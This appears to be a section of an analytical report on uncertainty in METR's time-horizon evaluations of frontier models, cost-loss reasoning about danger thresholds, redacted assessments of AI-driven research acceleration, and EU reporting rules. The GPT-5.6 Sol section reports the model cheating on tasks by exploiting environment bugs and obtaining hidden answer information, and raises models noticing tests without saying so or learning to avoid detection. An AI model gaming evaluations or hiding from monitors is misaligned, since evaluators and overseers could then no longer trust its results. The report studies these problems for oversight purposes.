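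The upper end of the interval depends on the model's failures at long tasks, and the test has few of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. But only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours.

Suppose a model fails two of those five. If METR redrew only these five tasks at random, 7.8% of the samples would contain no failures at all:

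(3/5)⁵ ≈ 0.078.

METR's real procedure redraws the shorter tasks too, but the same thing happens. Some samples contain hardly any failures on long tasks, so their horizons depend on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. The upper end of a 95% interval comes from the 2.5% of samples with the longest horizons, so it can reflect the shortage of hard tasks as much as the model's ability. The forecasters at Grand Forks had a similar problem when they extended their rating curve past the highest flow anyone had measured.

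METR had too few long tasks to set a firm ceiling for Opus 4.5, so it doubted that the upper end of the range, 20 hours, reflected what the model could do. The lower part of the range was uncertain too. In a commentary METR published later, one of the method's authors said they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 also changes with reasonable choices in the analysis:

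| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min |
| Assuming success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd, because a better record on easy tasks gives a lower 50% horizon. Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon, however, would nearly double without those failures, to over 2 hours.

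The adjustment for errors lowers the estimate because METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. About a fifth of the expert figures are wrong by more than a factor of four. METR stresses that the size of this adjustment is very uncertain. The result for private tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

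Opus 4.6 was clearly good at day-long tasks, but the test could not show how much longer a task it could manage. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the test that would take people more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

### A danger line at 16 hours

Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous at a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are both below that, so someone who saw only the estimates would release both models without further precautions.

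The intervals suggest a different answer if we treat them as rough probability distributions. Put half of the probability on each side of the estimate, and give each side its own log-normal spread, so that 2.5% lies beyond each end of the interval. For Opus 4.5, the standard deviation on the upper side is

ln(20.4 / 4.82) / 1.96 ≈ 0.74,

and the danger line is ln(16 / 4.82) ≈ 1.20 above the estimate. That is 1.63 standard deviations, which leaves about 5% of the probability above the line. For Opus 4.6, the standard deviation is 0.87 and the line is only 0.29 above the estimate, so the chance is 37%.

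If a model above the line were certain to cause the loss, a decision-maker with a cost-loss ratio between 5% and 37% should take the precaution for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.5. Below 5%, they should take it for both models, and above 37%, for neither. If a model above the line had only a 10% chance of causing the loss, the decision would differ between the two models only at ratios from 0.5% to 3.7%.

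These probabilities depend on the least reliable part of the interval. If the upper end for Opus 4.5 should have been 10 hours, as METR's doubts might suggest, its probability falls from 5% to less than 0.1%. For Opus 4.6, the probability is 18% if we start from the estimate for private tasks and keep the same relative spread, and 10% if we also adjust for errors in the human times. With either figure, a decision-maker with a ratio of 25% would drop the precaution for Opus 4.6, while one with a ratio of 8% would keep it.

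A more basic objection is that METR's interval is a confidence interval, so the decider needs a prior to turn it into a probability that the horizon is above 16 hours. For example, a decider might have expected a horizon of about 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6, because the best horizons had been doubling about every four months, and been 95% sure that it would be between 2.8 and 20 hours. Combining that prior with METR's result lowers the 37% to about 10%. Someone with no expectation might accept the 37%, but few people who follow AI closely are in that position.

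### Why the trend is firmer than the level

Most of the errors that make a single horizon uncertain have little effect on how fast horizons grow. If every human completion time in the test is double what it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next stays the same.

An error in one model's time horizon has less effect on the estimated doubling time when the trend covers a long period. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours seven years later. That is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were half or twice the estimate, the doubling time would still be between 5.5 and 6.3 months. A doubling time calculated from two neighbouring models is much less reliable. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and their estimates imply a doubling time of 1.9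 months. With the same error in the Opus 4.6 estimate, the true doubling time could be anywhere between 1 and 8 months.

Two reanalyses in late 2026 support this distinction. In October, Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the new estimates for older models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but they warned that difficulty could flatten or steepen again among longer tasks, which nobody had yet examined for this.

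In November, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis, which widened the intervals by 14% (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would put Opus 4.6's horizon at 15 to 18 hours, a range that includes the invented danger line, whereas METR's own adjustment for errors had moved the estimate well below it.

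Differences in skill among the people METR timed could still distort the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this and asked METR for it.

The trend is also firm only for tasks like those in the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models of September 2026, the projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

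The comparison has two weaknesses. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a broader index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the jobs that staff give an AI can't be done by anyone, no model can reach 80% success at any length. Even so, a factor of 133 is too large to dismiss, and METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. In an earlier study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks.

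### The update of November 2026

METR had known for some time that it needed harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. Harder tasks are expensive, mainly because people have to do them first so that METR can time them. Fifty new 40-hour tasks with four human attempts each would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. METR can save money by estimating the times instead, but the estimates are less accurate.

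On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the test, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On tasks that a program can check, the exponential growth had continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

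The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved on tasks requiring judgement too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

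The longer tasks let the test measure longer time horizons, so they should make estimates for models like Opus 4.6 more precise. They help less in judging whether AI can automate research, because research includes tasks that a program can't easily check, such as choosing what to study. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Decisions that need the trend and decisions that need the level

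Someone deciding this week whether to release a particular model needs to know that model's time horizon. If the rule sets a threshold of 16 hours, it hardly matters whether horizons double every four months or every seven.

Planning ahead depends more on the trend. Suppose the best models have a horizon of 40 hours, and a company wants much stronger security in place before they reach 167 hours, a month of human work. That threshold is about two doublings away, so the company has a little over 7 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and more than 14 months if it is 7 months. An error of a factor of two in today's level moves the date by one doubling time however far away the threshold is, but an error in the doubling time matters more the further away it is.

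Evaluators can also use the trend to estimate how soon a result will be out of date. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and a buffer that allows for one doubling lasts less than four months.

Some thresholds concern the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A model reaches it when AI capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic already had.

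A rate is sensible to measure for a threshold like this, because errors that affect every horizon equally cancel out. But the decider needs results from several models over a long enough period, since comparing only two could give a doubling time of one month or eight. Waiting for those results is also risky if progress really has accelerated.

A single new estimate can influence a forecast too much. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. After METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours, while warning against taking METR's estimate literally. In November, Faisal reports a horizon of a working week, which is closer to the January forecast. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed the test and the year was not over, but the trend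 alone would have been a reasonable guide.

### How the number reached readers

METR published its intervals, but they often didn't reach readers. Some charts cut off the tallest error bars. On a chart that ends at 20 hours, an interval that reaches 66 hours looks the same as one that reaches 21, which hides the clearest sign that the test is running out of hard tasks.

Headlines left out the range. The one on Faisal's article also left out the success rate, so a reader could easily conclude that AI reliably does a week's work. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That doubling refers to the length of the tasks, and METR points out in its commentary that it doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. If a model's users have to help it half as often, it may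 still fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes a person longer to fix.

METR explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is, and that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Other readers mistakenly take the horizon to be how long an AI can work alone.

On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty that had made the curves too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. This change is small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But someone who had seen only the original estimate, without the interval, might have thought that METR had made a serious mistake or that the model had got worse.

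When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR was right to add the notice and to give the estimate as "16 hours or more", since "16 hours" alone would have implied that the test could measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

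In such a result, a decider can rely most on the lower end of the interval. If the danger line is at 8 hours, Mythos Preview's horizon is very probably above it, and the decider can act on that. If the line is at 40 hours, the log-normal method used earlier gives a 7% chance that its horizon is above it. But that estimate depends on five long tasks and an assumed curve, so it is too weak to justify dropping a precaution. An evaluator could report that the horizon is probably above 8.5 hours and that the test cannot set an upper limit, and state how many more long tasks the test would need to set one.

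## When the score cannot be trusted: GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5

Mythos Preview passed too many of METR's tasks for the test to measure it. In June 2026, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: it couldn't tell how many tasks the model had really completed. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the expected answer or how the test would check its work.

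### Three time horizons for one model

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated Sol's time horizon in two other ways. The last column of this table uses an invented danger line of 40 hours and treats the intervals as rough probabilities, using the same log-normal method as for Opus 4.6.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance of being above 40 hours |
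|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 2.5% |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | about 75% |
| Counted as success | over 270 h | – | close to 100% |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

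Counting Sol's cheating attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed them if it had worked honestly, counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed, and discarding them assumes that they were much like the other attempts. The last assumption is doubtful because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and leaving those out would make it look more capable than it is. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the range extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

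Sol's ability without cheating probably lies between the first and last rows, but 11.3 hours isn't a firm minimum. If METR missed some cheating, those attempts count as successes under all three rules and could make every estimate too high.

The estimates are so far apart partly because METR's fitted curves are so flat. If Sol's curve is like Opus 4.6's, raising Sol's success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 87% is enough to move its time horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours.

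### Uncertainty that more data would not remove

None of METR's intervals accounts for uncertainty about which scoring rule to use. The interval under the standard rule ends at 40 hours, so it excludes the 71-hour estimate from a different rule. The interval under the rule that discards some attempts starts at 13 hours, so it excludes the 11.3-hour estimate, which also comes from a different rule.

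A larger test would not help if the model kept cheating at the same rate. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in eight, fails honestly in six and cheats in six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, with 95% intervals of roughly 19–61% and 50–90%. With 2,000 attempts in the same proportions, the intervals shrink to 38–42% and 68–72%, but the estimates still differ by 30 percentage points.

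To combine the estimates, someone has to judge how believable each scoring rule is. Leave out the third row for simplicity, and let w be the weight on discarding the attempts. The chance that Sol is above the 40-hour line is then

0.025(1 − w) + 0.75w.

If a model above the line is certain to cause the loss, a decider with a cost-loss ratio of 5% should take the precaution once w is above 3.4%, and one with a ratio of 20% should take it once w is above 24%. The second decider therefore needs much more doubt about the standard rule before acting. METR can read what the model did in each attempt, so it is much better placed than most deciders to suggest a value for w. Even a range would help if METR can't defend a precise figure, since "below 10%" would settle the second decision.

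How to score cheating also depends on the danger being evaluated. A model that fakes a result has not advanced AI research, so counting cheating as failure is a sensible default when evaluating the risk of automated AI research. For cyberattacks or loss of control, a model's ability and tendency to break a task's rules may be the most important finding.

### Why METR still reached a conclusion

METR rejected its own measurements but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks.

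A rough calculation shows that the trend is good evidence against the highest estimate, 270 hours. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours about four months earlier. If the best horizons double every four months, a leading model in June would have a horizon of about 24 hours. Reaching 270 hours would have required four and a half doublings in those four months instead of one, or a doubling every 27 days.

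The trend calculation is weaker evidence about the 40-hour line, because it would give 48 hours if horizons had started to double every two months. It also assumes that progress has not suddenly sped up, but a sudden speedup is one of the things a test for automated research should detect.

The benchmark scores could fill that gap, but METR's summary does not name the benchmarks or give the scores. A government deciding on deployment could ask OpenAI for both, along with rival models' scores on the same benchmarks and an account of whether Sol could have cheated on those too. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions influence how often models cheat, so the government could also ask for the affected tasks to be rerun with the loopholes closed and the rules stated more clearly. This would show how many of those tasks Sol can do without cheating.

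The conclusion about the Critical threshold is still safer than any conclusion about the 40-hour line. A model that completes half of the well-defined tasks that take people 71 hours may still be far from running a research programme alone. Someone choosing a precaution for models above 40 hours can't rely on METR's "not Critical" conclusion, because the two thresholds require different levels of ability.

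METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. But it warned that a future model that misbehaved much less might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer adds that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without saying so. Similarly, if METR detected no cheating in a later model, it would report a single interval for the model's time horizon, whether the model had worked honestly or cheated unnoticed.

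### Three Mythos models and no upper bound

METR's summaries for three versions of Claude Mythos contain no time horizon in their conclusions about automated research. They give the judgement in words:

| Model | METR's wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for projects spanning several weeks | 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, an open-ended research task, past trends and a little information from Anthropic |
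| Mythos 5.1 (September) | The same phrase | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview from Anthropic, past trends, three METR tests and an undisclosed source |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | "uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research | METR's own tests, and information from Anthropic that included a questionnaire and an interview |

METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find its limit. The case for "likely unable" therefore depended on the trend, Anthropic's information and the model's visible weaknesses. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on the open-ended task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more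 tests and more information from the developer.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 working days of access and far more data from Anthropic. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 at a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR considered these tasks closer to the judgement that real research requires. An interview with an Anthropic researcher supported this assessment.

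A source that METR could not disclose also made it more confident about the upper bound on the model's abilities. The Mythos 5 tests had failed to provide that bound, so readers cannot examine the evidence that may have mattered most.

METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and based this mainly on the same training contest and on what Anthropic had told it. METR made these observations by 23 September but published them on 9 November. Anthropic released the model that day in two forms, as it had with Mythos 5.1, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then METR had learned much more about research inside Anthropic, and it referred readers to that later work for its broader view.

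### What "likely unable" can support

Readers take "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, so "likely unable" leaves a 1% to 50% chance that the model can automate research. That range is narrow enough for some decisions. Suppose a model with this ability would have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a precaution would prevent half of that loss. The precaution is then worth $5 billion a year if the model has the ability. Closer monitoring of how staff use the model costs $20 million a year, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.4%. METR's wording is enough to justify it, because even the low end of the range is 1%. Keeping the model out of the company's most sensitive research costs $1 billion a year, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. For that decision, the decision-maker needs a number, or at least a statement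 that the chance is below 20%.

Using the same words for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also hides any change between them, as OpenAI's repeated sentence did for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's risk levels had a similar problem. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" on 25 June. In September it raised the level to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because of incidents in its cyber tests. Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary for Mythos 5 would have seen "low" for both models and missed the increase.

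METR's phrase also covers only part of Anthropic's threshold, which a model can reach either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating research. A model that can't run a long project alone could still double the speed of the people who do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked more directly whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold, so a company can't treat its summaries as certifying that the model is below one.

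The numbers available for Mythos 5.1 can't show how many researchers the model could replace. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Mythos 5 scored 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5). Each interval contains the other model's estimate. Anthropic makes the intervals by recalculating the index many times with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they show how much the score depends on which benchmarks are included.

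Another Anthropic test, CoBench, is more useful for the decision. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and must find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counted Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence against that ability. The 85% is a judgement, but readers can dispute it and see what result would change the company's mind. One of Mowshowitz's main complaints in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the lack of such figures elsewhere. Mowshowitz calls threshold decisions "ultimately a function of vibes" and says Anthropic should state what higher score in biology would have triggered the next level.

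Evaluators can also measure acceleration directly. Anthropic once asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity. The average answer was about fourfold, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, and METR suspected that the staff had overestimated. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids self-reports. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models on one task with a clear measure of success, it doesn't show how much either model speeds up research as a whole. But decision-makers can use its result in a calculation, which they can't do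 with METR's description of Mythos 5.1, "noticeably accelerate".

### "Around twice", with most of the key evidence redacted

METR examined Anthropic much more closely between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

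The main public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

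These differences matter because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a factor of two. If we read the interval for the 1.9 as a rough log-normal distribution, there is a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The threshold also concerns the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would have doubled the pace only if the total was at least

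1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25.

The chance of that is about 20%. The wording of the threshold therefore matters as much here as the error bar, because a decision-maker with a 30% cut-off would act if the threshold counts all acceleration in which AI is a plausible cause, but not if it counts only AI's own contribution.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.2, so readers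 could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold should come well before serious danger, so the probability that a company has crossed it can be close to 50% while the risk remains low.

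The news coverage reported the central figure and little else. AP (2026) summarized the assessment by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but gave no range and did not mention well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gave the 1.1-to-2.9 range, the lower figure of 1.4 and the limits on METR's access, in just two short paragraphs.

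### The case for confidentiality

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This protects Anthropic commercially, but it is also a safety reason, because if the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing how one company sped it up could make the danger worse.

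Confidentiality also makes access possible, because a company that had to publish everything it showed an evaluator would probably show much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative is no assessment.

The objection is that the company under assessment chooses what readers can check, though METR's agreement with Anthropic limits this problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

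The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol had been weaker. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reassuring summary under those terms is less informative than the same summary from an evaluator who was free to publish an alarming one.

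Redaction notices do not cover all hidden evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR marked places where such evidence had influenced its own conclusions.

### What readers can still infer

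METR's record gives some reason to trust its account of evidence that others can't see. METR (2026) publicly concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Because METR published that criticism, it is less likely to be hiding disagreement now, but it could still have misinterpreted the redacted data.

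The public benchmark index gives 1.9 and METR's overall estimate is about two, so the redacted evidence did not move the central estimate far. METR's range, from about 1.3 to 3, is wider than the index's own interval, which suggests that the redacted evidence did not make METR more certain than the index alone would have. Mowshowitz concludes that METR has a stronger case than it could show publicly. I would not go that far, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

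The redactions are not a sign of bad news either. Anthropic's stated reason would lead it to remove a chart of training efficiency whether the chart showed research speeding up or slowing down, since both results would help a competitor.

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. The benchmark index can't replace that analysis, because it measures past progress. Outside readers therefore can't check METR's finding, and should probably give it less weight in a forecast than the estimate of current speed.

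Government officials do not have to rely only on the public evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and a confidential briefing could serve the same purpose. Suppose officials put the chance that Anthropic has crossed its threshold at 40% based on the public evidence, and that a crossing would lead to an expected loss of $1 billion unless they took a precaution costing $200 million. They should take the precaution, because the expected loss without it is $400 million. Now suppose the redacted evidence would move their estimate to 10% or 70%, with equal probability. At 10% they would skip the precaution and face an expected loss of $100 million, and at 70% they would still pay the $200 million. The average is $150 million, so reading the evidence is worth up to $50 million to them, even if it is never made public.

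## What rules and proposed standards ask evaluators to report

A confidential briefing helps officials only if it gives them something they can compare with a cost-loss ratio. The European Union has written detailed rules on what developers must tell its regulator. US officials forced two models off the market in June 2026 without publishing capability evidence for the order. Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting evaluation results, each showing a different part of the uncertainty.

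### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet that duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

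Companies that sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may report the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros, a pair of phrases such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". A decision-maker can compare the first two formats with a cost-loss ratio, but not the last two, because "unlikely" could mean 2% or 40%, and "moderate" doesn't separate the probability from the size of the loss. The Code is stricter about forecasts of when a company's models will reach the next level of risk, and requires companies to give the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

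The requirements for evaluation quality are in an appendix, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Results must be valid within the test, carry over to real conditions and be reproducible. Companies can demonstrate validity within the test with, for example, large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. The examples don't include confidence intervals. The rule on elicitation is firmer, requiring testers to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could.

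The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. METR had half that time with Mythos 5.1. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also notes that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. Access affects the error bars because limits on the number of queries can leave evaluators with too few results for a statistically significant finding.

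Before release, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. The company has to justify its decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Deciders can use these conditions to recognize which new findings should reopen the decision.

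### Safety margins

Companies that follow the Code decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with "tiers" that they define themselves. Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A tier based only on capability includes neither a probability nor a severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards in other fields define risk by those two quantities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that tiers could instead reflect the harm a system is expected to cause, which would bring them much closer to the cost-loss rule.

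The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for several sources of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, similar assessments have been wrong before, and attackers may get around the safeguards. In practice, a margin lowers the capability threshold. For example, a company that believes danger begins at a score of 75% and sets a margin of 8 points requires stronger safeguards from 67%.

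That margin implies a cost-loss ratio. Suppose that harm is certain above 75% and impossible below it, that the safeguards would prevent all of it, and that the uncertainty about the model's true score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that scores just under 67% then has a 16% chance of being over the danger line. A company that releases it without the safeguards is behaving as if they cost at least 16% of the loss they would prevent. The same 8 points imply very different ratios when the uncertainty changes:

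| Standard deviation | Chance that a model scoring just under 67% is over the line |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.3% |
| 8 points | 16% |
| 16 points | 31% |

A decision-maker who knows only the margin can't tell which row applies, and can't distinguish a model at 66% from one at 40%, because both pass. Like any yes-or-no verdict, the margin also sets the same ratio for everyone.

A predictable error can also use up part of a margin without the reader knowing. If better tools usually add 4 points to a model's score, only 4 of the 8 points are left, and the chance in the middle row rises from 16% to 31%.

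A big advantage of a fixed margin is that the company sets it before seeing the score, so managers under pressure to release a model can't argue for a lower probability of danger. Companies could keep that advantage and still state the chance of danger at the threshold. The Code already requires them to explain their margins to the AI Office, and including the standard deviation would add one line to that explanation.

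### The US withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

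The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

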